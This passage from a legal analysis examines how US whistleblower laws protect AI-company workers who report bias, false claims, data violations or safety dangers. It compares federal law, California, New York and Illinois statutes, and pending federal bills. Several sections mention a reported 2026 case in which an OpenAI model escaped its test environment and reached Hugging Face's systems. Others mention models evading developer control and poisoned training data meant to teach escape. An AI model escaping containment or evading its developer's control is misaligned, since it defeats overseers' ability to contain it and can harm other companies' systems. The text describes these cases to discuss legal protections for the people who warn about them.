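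Federal law thus protects the engineer's report about the sales claim only in some circumstances. If her firm is listed, she can argue under Sarbanes-Oxley that it committed wire fraud by lying in electronic messages to get customers' money. The Labor Department's appeals board has held that such fraud need not target shareholders, though some courts have read the law more narrowly. If the firm is unlisted and sells only to private customers, she will have to rely on state law.

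### What California and New York cover

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law protect private-sector workers in every industry. They apply even when reporting is part of the worker's job, so bias testers avoid the problem they face under Title VII.

| | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | A suspected violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A suspected violation, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
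| Whose conduct | Not limited to the employer | The employer's own activity, policy or practice |
| Who can claim | Employees, including some whom a labour contractor supplies | Current and former employees, and independent contractors who have no employees of their own |
| Money beyond ordinary losses | A penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, payable to the worker | A penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton conduct |

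The New York law used to be much narrower. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* shows that, apart from health care fraud, a worker had to report an actual violation that also endangered public health or safety. The engineer's bias test would not have qualified, since an unfair rejection rarely endangers anyone's safety. An amendment that took effect in 2022 requires only a reasonable belief in either a violation or a danger. New York usually expects workers to tell the employer before they go to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

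California's law is better suited than New York's to reports about customers. An employee who reports that a customer is using her company's model to run investment scams is disclosing a violation of law, even if her employer has done nothing illegal. In New York she would have to show that the employer's own practice was unlawful or dangerous, perhaps because the employer knew about the scams and kept the account open.

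California also protects the engineer's report about the sales claim, whoever the customers are. The FTC Act itself would give her no claim, but because it is a federal statute, a worker who reports a suspected breach of it to a government agency or a manager can use section 1102.5. She could do so even if the manager already knew that the sales claim was false, because California's Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*, a 2023 case about unpaid wages, that a worker can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows of it. However, section 1102.5 does not cover employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information, so a worker's protection is more open to dispute when she hands over internal files.

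### Violations in the training data

State laws are especially important for reports about training data because neither US copyright law nor the federal criminal law on child sexual abuse material gives workers a claim for retaliation. A separate provision of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for truthfully telling a law enforcement officer about a federal offence, but only prosecutors can enforce it, so a worker who wants her job back has to rely on another law.

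The standard of reasonable belief can matter a great deal in copyright disputes. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company in 2024 of breaking copyright law by training ChatGPT on protected work. OpenAI maintained that its use was lawful. In 2025 federal judges reached different conclusions about when companies may train on copyrighted material without permission. While the law is unsettled, an employee can reasonably believe that her company is infringing even if a court later disagrees. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she told a manager or a government agency, but it does not cover a report to the press.

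Whether collecting data violates privacy law depends on the kind of data and where people live. Taking facts from public web pages may not break any privacy law, but Illinois, for instance, requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces. If a company took such scans from photographs without that consent, an employee in California or New York could report it as a suspected violation.

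Sexual images of children are the clearest case, since knowingly possessing them is a federal crime. A company that collected billions of images automatically may not know that it has any. Once an employee reports internally where they are, the company can no longer keep them innocently, and any later failure to act is much harder to excuse. The employee should record where the files are and leave them in place, because copying them as evidence could also be a crime.

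The engineer's finding about scraped résumés is the hardest of her three to fit under any of these laws. A website's terms are a contract, and breaching a contract does not by itself violate a statute or regulation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis to employers. An appeals court found in 2022 that the copying probably did not break the main federal law against hacking, but later that year a lower court held that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

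If the engineer reports only that her firm ignored the website's terms, neither state's law is likely to protect her. She has a better claim if she reports that the firm copied whole résumés without permission, because their writers may hold copyright in the wording. If the firm got past a login or another technical barrier, she could also reasonably suspect a breach of the hacking law. She would be wise to include these facts in her first report, because a court will ask what she believed at the time and might doubt a theory she raised only after she was dismissed.

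### Proving that a report led to a dismissal

Even when a law plainly covers a report, the worker has to show a connection between the report and the employer's action against her. The Supreme Court explained how this works under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024).

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor, who had given him a very strong review a couple of months earlier, recommended removing him from the company's head count, and UBS fired him in February. A claim like his goes through five steps:

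1. The worker shows that he made a report the law protects. Murray had told his supervisor about conduct that he believed broke SEC rules.
2. He shows that the employer knew. This is harder after an anonymous report, although section 1102.5 also covers an employer who merely believes that the worker reported something or may do so.
3. He shows that the employer took action against him, such as dismissal or demotion.
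4. He shows that the report was a contributing factor in that action, though it need not have been the main one.
5. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the report. UBS blamed difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss, but the jury was not convinced.

The worker only has to show that the first four points are more likely true than not, while the employer has to prove the fifth by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard.

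UBS argued that Murray also had to prove retaliatory intent, meaning something like hostility towards him. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer breaks the law if it dismisses someone because of a protected report, even if the manager holds no grudge and thinks the worker would be happier elsewhere. This could matter at AI companies, where a manager may sincerely believe a persistent safety researcher is a poor fit for the team.

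In February 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned Murray's victory in *Murray v. UBS*, cancelling an award of $903,300 and about $1.77 million in legal fees. The trial judge had told jurors to count a report as a contributing factor if it had "tended to affect" the dismissal in any way. The Second Circuit ruled that the report must actually help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults lawyers before firing a whistleblower, where the whistleblowing has affected how the company proceeds but may have played no part in the decision to fire. One judge dissented, and several other federal appeals courts had used the broader wording in earlier cases. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in November 2025, almost fourteen years after UBS fired Murray.

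Title VII makes retaliation harder for workers to prove. Under *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), an employee has to prove that the employer would not have acted against her if she had not complained. Suppose the résumé firm fires the engineer partly for reporting the bias test and partly for missing deadlines. Under Title VII, she has to show that the firm would not have fired her for the deadlines alone. California uses a two-stage test like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, so the firm would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the deadlines anyway. Although Title VII is the more obvious law for a report about sex discrimination, she would probably do better to rely on section 1102.5 as well. New York's section 740 lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds, and its text does not require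 clear and convincing evidence.

### The January dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content for adults in ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had also raised child-safety concerns. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised. It alleges that she discriminated against a male employee, which she calls "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

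If she brought a claim under California law, she could easily show that OpenAI took action against her. The company referred to issues she had raised, which suggests that at least some people there knew about them, but she would have to connect that knowledge to the decision.

The first step might be the difficult one, because objecting that a product is unwise, or even harmful, is not the same as reporting a violation. If she had warned that the planned safeguards would expose children to material that the law forbids companies to show them, section 1102.5 could apply. It is not clear from public accounts whether she connected her concerns to any law.

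To argue that her objections led to her dismissal, she could point out that it came within weeks of them. OpenAI could point to the discrimination allegation instead. The company's account would be more believable if the male employee complained before she opposed the launch. Hers would be more believable if the complaint surfaced only afterwards, or if OpenAI had treated similar allegations against other executives more leniently.

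A court might not have to decide whether she had discriminated against anyone. OpenAI could win if it honestly believed the allegation and would have fired her for it anyway, even if the allegation was false. It could lose if the allegation was true but would normally have led to only a warning.

A dispute in October 2026 involved a defence more closely tied to AI researchers' work. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety.

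In Beiermeister's case, the alleged misconduct was separate from her objections. A breach of information policy can be much harder to separate from a report, because reporting a failed test usually means telling someone about confidential results. If the breach consisted only of a protected report, the employer would be citing the report itself as its reason for the dismissal. The employer would have a much stronger defence if the worker had also sent unrelated files to people who didn't need them.

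### Serious harm that breaks no law

These rules on proof help only workers whose reports are covered by a statute, and some of the most serious warnings about AI are not. Ben Gantt, a law student at Harvard, describes an employee who learns that a chatbot leads users to form emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. The employee may have persuasive evidence of harm but be unable to name a law the company has broken. In New York, she could argue that the chatbot poses a substantial and specific danger to public health, but in California, section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably suspected a violation.

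Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception among the states, but the Institute for Law & AI describes a similar rule in Illinois. The Illinois law protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Both laws help only workers covered by New York or Illinois law, and most of the leading developers are in California.

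Even the broader laws may miss some dangers. Sayidali and colleagues describe a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned of an attack on another company's computers could argue under New York law that it endangered public safety, but a judge might take that term to mean only physical injury. Unlike the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the New York law does not mention national security.

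Workers who report a danger can try to gain protection by connecting it to a violation. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), his lawsuit alleges that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, links the case to section 1102.5, which protects employees who report information they have reasonable cause to believe "discloses a violation". xAI can therefore argue that predicting future violations is not enough. Kim's case would be stronger if he had identified a particular unlawful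 practice already under way.

Courts may also protect workers whom no statute covers. In many states, an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and Kim's suit includes a claim for wrongful discharge. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will apply this doctrine to a particular report, and New York's courts have refused to adopt it as a general doctrine. An employee who warns the government about a lawful but dangerous model may not learn whether she was protected until years after losing her job.

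A company's false public statement can be the violation that an employee otherwise lacks. If the company advertises that a model passed a safety test that it failed, an employee in California can report the deception, and her report will also describe the danger. She has no false statement to report if the company publishes nothing about the test and no law requires it to. Similarly, the engineer at the résumé firm can challenge a claim about licensed data only because the sales staff made one.

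## Laws written for AI workers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Unlike most general whistleblower laws, some of these laws and bills protect workers who report a serious danger even when the company has broken no rule.

Two cases help to compare these laws. The first is the engineer with the biased résumé model. The second is a tester at a leading AI developer who believes that a model under evaluation could escape its test environment and get into another company's computers, as an OpenAI model did in 2026 when it reached Hugging Face's systems. She spots the weakness before anything has happened, but her managers want to continue the test.

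### Whom California's SB 53 protects, and from what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

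Within these companies, SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An earlier draft also covered contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The final definition clearly includes the tester, probably leaves out most data engineers, and does not mention contractors.

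A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

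- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also does not count risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

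Alternatively, the employee may believe that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires large ones to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that promises a safety test and then skips it may therefore have broken state law, even if the test would have found no problems.

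METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out in its comparison of these laws that any employee in California can report that kind of violation. Section 1102.5 now covers violations of SB 53. The limit to safety staff therefore matters most when someone outside the safety team discovers a catastrophic danger at a company that is following all its published rules. A data engineer in that position would probably have no protection under either law.

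### SB 53's internal channel and remedies

Large frontier developers must give their safety staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

Anonymity may not last long if only three people worked on the evaluation. It can also make it harder to prove, in a later retaliation claim, that the company knew who had reported.

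A worker who sues under SB 53 has the same two-stage test of proof as under section 1102.5, and the court can make the company pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to grant it, the judge has to consider whether the company's conduct will frighten her colleagues into silence. Trevor Murray's dispute with UBS lasted almost fourteen years, so a quick order could help a worker more than damages at the end.

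SB 53 does not list back pay or damages among its remedies, but its remedies add to those of other California laws, so a worker who has reported a violation can also use section 1102.5. A tester who reported only a danger has a less certain claim to lost pay.

It is too early to say how much workers have used the law. The state exempts their reports from public records requests, and the Attorney General's yearly summaries, which will give only anonymised totals, begin in January 2027. *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for legislators from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, includes a cost estimate noting that the bill did not make clear who would enforce the whistleblower protections.

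### Why biased or unlawful data rarely counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 does not protect the résumé engineer. Her firm's model is not general-purpose and is far too small to be covered, and her job does not involve critical safety incidents.

She would be no better protected if a leading developer had built the same model and employed her on its safety team. If the model wrongly rejected 250,000 women and each lost $5,000 in pay, the total would be $1.25 billion, above the law's financial threshold. But lost wages are hard to describe as property damage, 250,000 rejections are not a single incident, and rejecting job applicants is not among the model actions the law lists.

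The same problem affects reports about unlawfully gathered data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. If an employee reported similar downloading today, it would not qualify as a catastrophic risk, however much the company eventually had to pay, because people at the company would have downloaded the books, not a model acting without oversight.

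Training data can meet the threshold if it makes the model dangerous. A developer might stop filtering out laboratory instructions for making pathogens, leaving the finished model able to guide someone through the work. An attacker might plant examples that teach a model to escape its developer's control. Whether the company obtained the data lawfully does not matter in either case.

Another California law is more useful for reports about ordinary data problems. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text or images, to publish documentation about their training data. An employee who finds that the documentation is missing could report a violation of that law and rely on section 1102.5 for protection. The résumé engineer could not do this if her model only sorts applications, because it would not be generative AI.

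### The tester under SB 53

The tester has a much better claim. She is on the safety staff, and a model that breaks out is evading its developer's control. Its entry into another company's computers could also be a cyberattack without human oversight.

She may have difficulty showing that the harm would be large enough. If she expects the model to read a few files before someone shuts it down, she is not describing a billion-dollar loss. She might argue that a company like Hugging Face supplies models to many others, so an intruder there could damage thousands of businesses at once. Whether that gives her reasonable cause depends on technical details she may not know before the test.

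She may have more success reporting a violation of the company's own safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company has promised in its framework to isolate models during dangerous tests, and her team has connected this one to the internet, she can report the violation without estimating the damage.

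How much employees can report depends on how the company worded its promise. Developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that commits only to "appropriate" precautions gives its employees much less to report.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The act closely follows SB 53, with the same computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, and it also limits whistleblower protections to safety staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

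The Illinois version omits SB 53's provisions on legal fees, proof and temporary orders. It also states that nothing in the act creates a private right of action, so a tester who suffers retaliation apparently cannot sue under the act itself.

SB 315 also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which does allow workers to sue and can give them back their jobs and lost pay. The amendment protects any employee, not only safety staff, who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The general act already protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. That protection would serve the tester better than the provisions written for workers like her, because she would not have to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She would still have to persuade a court that an attack on another company's computers endangers public safety.

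The general act also protects the résumé engineer if she works in Illinois and reports what she believes is unlawful discrimination, but SB 315 gives her no additional protection.

Employees will have fewer violations of SB 315 to report in its first year, because the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor don't begin until January 2028. The act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct this, but some employees may not want to risk having their reports disclosed.

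New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers and also takes effect in January 2027. METR describes it as similar to California's law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. Early versions of the bill included protections for employees, but the final act appears to leave whistleblower protection to section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

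New York workers lose little protection because of this, since section 740 will protect an employee who reports that her company missed the 72-hour deadline, whether or not she works on safety. The tester and the résumé engineer can also use section 740, though the tester faces the same doubt about computer attacks as in Illinois.

Legislators in other states have tried to pass similar laws. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) proposed whistleblower protections for work on frontier models, but METR's comparison, updated in July 2026, lists only the California, New York and Illinois laws.

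### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which has much wider coverage. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to the résumé firm as well as to OpenAI.

The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means, such as a poorly guarded server that holds an unreleased model. An AI violation can be either of two things:

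- a violation of any federal law in connection with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The worker needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports falls into one of these categories.

The bill would help the résumé engineer a great deal, although its supporters talk mostly about advanced models. Her bias report concerns a possible breach of Title VII through the use of AI, and her report on the sales claim concerns a possible breach of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The bill's protection would matter more for the second report, because that act does not itself protect against retaliation. A report about the scraping would be as hard to bring under the bill as it is under state law.

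The bill would also help the tester. She would not have to predict a catastrophe, and its reference to national security fits a warning about an uncontrolled cyberattack. If the same weakness could let outsiders obtain the model, she could also report it as a security vulnerability.

The main problem for a worker would be the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They say that no other federal whistleblower law contains such a condition, that it forces workers to show both a danger and a poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

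This objection is good but slightly overstated. Because the bill protects reasonable belief, the tester would need only grounds for thinking the response was inadequate, not proof that it was. She would run little risk of losing protection if her managers had ignored her warning. But if they ordered a two-day review and then went ahead, she would have to guess whether a judge would find her dissatisfaction reasonable before she went to the government.

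The bill has other gaps. It covers violations of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless her report also fitted another part of the definition. It also does not cover a company's failure to follow its own safety rules. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes covering such failures, and gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. SB 53 already partly does this in California by making large developers' published frameworks binding.

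The bill may also fail to protect outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues note that independent organisations often test models under unpaid partnerships with the developer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so a developer could cut off a critical evaluator's access without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

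### What a worker could claim under the federal bill

A worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The rules of proof would be the same as under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, where they favour the worker.

A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. An engineer who earned $200,000 a year and lost 18 months' pay, or $300,000, would receive $600,000 plus interest. The bill offers no reward for the information.

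Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue. Those complaints follow the procedure of an aviation safety law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, with other limits that depend on when the worker learned the facts, so someone who read only the part about lawsuits might miss the 90-day deadline.

Gitau and colleagues would strengthen the remedies by letting courts issue temporary orders, as SB 53 does, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. They would also have courts presume retaliation if an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of her report, though the employer could rebut this. This presumption could help someone in the position of Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objections,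 if those objections qualified as protected reports.

They also want the bill to mention immigration status. A worker whose visa depends on her employer may fear deportation more than losing her salary, and double back pay would not help her much if she has already had to leave the country.

### Progress in Congress

Congress appears not to have enacted any of these federal protections by early December 2026. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's labour committee when he introduced it. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding that protection.

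*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the defence bill by mid-October. The whistleblower amendment can become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers agree on. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors have to start again.

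A wider proposal could add some protections and remove others. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). One section would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Another would put state laws on AI model development under federal control, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could override the frontier laws of all three states. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 would probably survive, but they would no longer protect employees who report breaches of SB 53 if SB 53 no longer imposed duties.

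In July the same representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the wider draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face incident, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped to add rules on containing models.

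The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer than SB 53 to addressing the tester's concern in one respect, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. But Sayidali and colleagues' August survey of federal whistleblower proposals discussed the wider draft, not this bill.

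| Law or bill | Workers | Reportable harm | Main remedies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Legal fees, temporary court orders | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety staff of frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 315 | No private lawsuit under the act | In force from January 2027 |
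| Illinois Whistleblower Act, as SB 315 amends it | All employees | Any violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Job back, lost pay | In force; amendment from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Apparently leaves workers to section 740 | As in section 740 | As in section 740 | In force from January 2027 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations involving AI, poorly handled dangers, weak security | Job back, double back pay, damages | Not enacted |

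### The argument over thresholds

Winshell's headline calls SB 53's protections an illusion. The law's danger provision is certainly narrow, because it protects only workers who hold certain jobs and have evidence of a specific kind of very large harm. The Institute for Law & AI made a similar complaint about the earlier draft, even though that draft covered contractors. The institute's example was a company whose tests show that a model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection under that draft.

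Legislators later lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50, but the change doesn't help that employee. A bomber who follows a model's advice acts by his own choice, and the law's list of weapons doesn't include conventional explosives. Hundreds of people could die in such a bombing without the risk counting as "catastrophic" under the law.

"Illusion" is too strong, however, because SB 53 created new duties, such as the duty to follow a published safety framework, and any employee in California can now report a breach of them under section 1102.5. These duties may help more whistleblowers than SB 53's chapter on whistleblowing does.

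People who favour narrow laws worry partly that broader ones would expose secrets. The Institute for Law & AI wants broader protection than SB 53 offers, but warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's technology by hiring one of its employees. Protecting public disclosures of dangerous abilities could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce those abilities.

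These are good reasons to restrict what workers may disclose and to whom, but they do little to justify a high threshold of harm. A confidential report to the state's Attorney General about a $50 million risk doesn't need to reveal more than a report about a $5 billion one.

The worry about weak claims is more serious. Safety staff routinely raise possible dangers as part of their job. If a law protected every such warning, almost any dismissed safety researcher could point to a recent protected report, and the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had dismissed her for another reason. Some companies might respond by keeping poor performers, and others by hiring fewer safety researchers.

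The usual alternative to a catastrophe threshold is to protect only warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, which excludes general unease about where AI is heading. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. New York has applied a similar test to private employers since 2022. The number of weak claims there would be better evidence than predictions of whether the standard invites them.

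Workers are also unlikely to have the information they need to show that a risk meets a high threshold. Before the test begins, the tester cannot know whether a breakout would cost $10 million or $2 billion. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause, so she does not have to be right, but she may lose her protection if a judge thinks she had too little evidence for the larger figure. Her employer probably knows more about what the model could reach, but has no reason to help her estimate the cost.

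The lower threshold therefore seems better for confidential reports to the government or within the company. It would make little difference to the résumé engineer, whose evidence is about unfairness and false claims. She would gain much more from the federal bill's protection for reports of any federal violation involving AI, a provision that has drawn far less debate.

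## Who may be told: employers, governments, outside experts and the press

If the résumé engineer works in California and gives the same account of the bias test to her manager, the state attorney general and a newspaper, section 1102.5 protects the first two reports but not the third. Most US whistleblower laws likewise protect only reports made to the recipients they list.

The lists of who may be told tend to include people who can act on a report without spreading it. A manager usually has access to the company's secrets already, and a regulator can investigate and generally has to protect what it learns. An outside safety expert may understand the problem better than either, and a journalist may get a faster response, but neither the expert nor the journalist normally owes the company confidentiality.

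### Reports inside the company

For reports made inside a company, Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 both require a recipient who has authority over the worker or the power to investigate the problem. A tester meets that condition if she warns her team leader, but not if she only complains to a friend in marketing. A company hotline should normally qualify, since its purpose is to pass reports to people who investigate them. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

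One limit on protection for internal reports comes from the Dodd-Frank Act. Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres, fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, soon after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint to the Labor Department under Sarbanes-Oxley. He sued instead under Dodd-Frank, which lets workers go straight to court and gives them up to six years to do so in most cases.

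In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect Somers because he had told only his employer. The act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

Suppose a worker at an AI company tells the finance director on Monday that executives lied to investors about a safety test. The company fires her on Friday, and she writes to the SEC the following week. She cannot sue under Dodd-Frank because she had not reported to the SEC before she was fired. If she had written to the SEC on Wednesday, she could sue under the act, even if the company fired her for what she had told the finance director. Without Dodd-Frank, she could still bring a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company were listed, but at an unlisted start-up she would probably have no federal claim.

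Many whistleblowers report internally first, as most employers ask them to, but Dodd-Frank does not protect them from retaliation unless they have also reported to the SEC. In 2019 the House voted 410 to 12 to extend the protection to internal reports, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Until Congress changes the law, a worker who suspects securities fraud is safer telling both her manager and the SEC, in writing, before her employer retaliates.

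An internal report can also qualify for protection without achieving anything. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter from members of Congress about two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which relies on New York Times reporting, executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

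### Regulators, Congress and lawyers

Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency. SB 53's whistleblower rules name only the state's Attorney General and "a federal authority", although the act also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. If a tester reported a violation to that office, section 1102.5 would still protect her. If she reported only a danger, she would be wise to send the same report to the Attorney General.

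Some whistleblower laws clearly protect reports to Congress, but others may not. Sarbanes-Oxley and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover reports to any member or committee of Congress. New York's section 740 counts members of Congress and their staff as a public body. California's section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. That should cover testimony to a committee, but it might not cover a phone call to a member whose committee hasn't opened an inquiry.

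Members of Congress can draw attention to a problem that an agency has neglected. In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI for information about its safety work, as Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports. Their letter followed press reports that employees thought the company had rushed its safety tests, and that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. But a worker who gives members technical secrets has little control over what happens next, because members are free to publish what they hear and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in Congress.

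A worker's own lawyer rarely appears in these lists, though talking to one is usually the safest first step, because the conversation is privileged. A lawyer can also submit a tip to the SEC for a client who wants to stay anonymous. Giving a lawyer files is riskier, even though US trade secret law grants immunity for some confidential disclosures to lawyers. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), an employee who had joined an equal-pay lawsuit gave her lawyers confidential customer files, which she hoped would jog her memory about retaliation. A federal appeals court held that Title VII did not protect her, because the files themselves showed nothing about discrimination.

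### Outside experts and journalists

Two auditors at Boeing told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls over the company's financial computer systems, and Boeing fired them. They argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected them because a newspaper article might reach Congress or a regulator. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court rejected that argument because the act lists who may receive protected disclosures, and the list does not include the press. The same reasoning would exclude an outside safety group.

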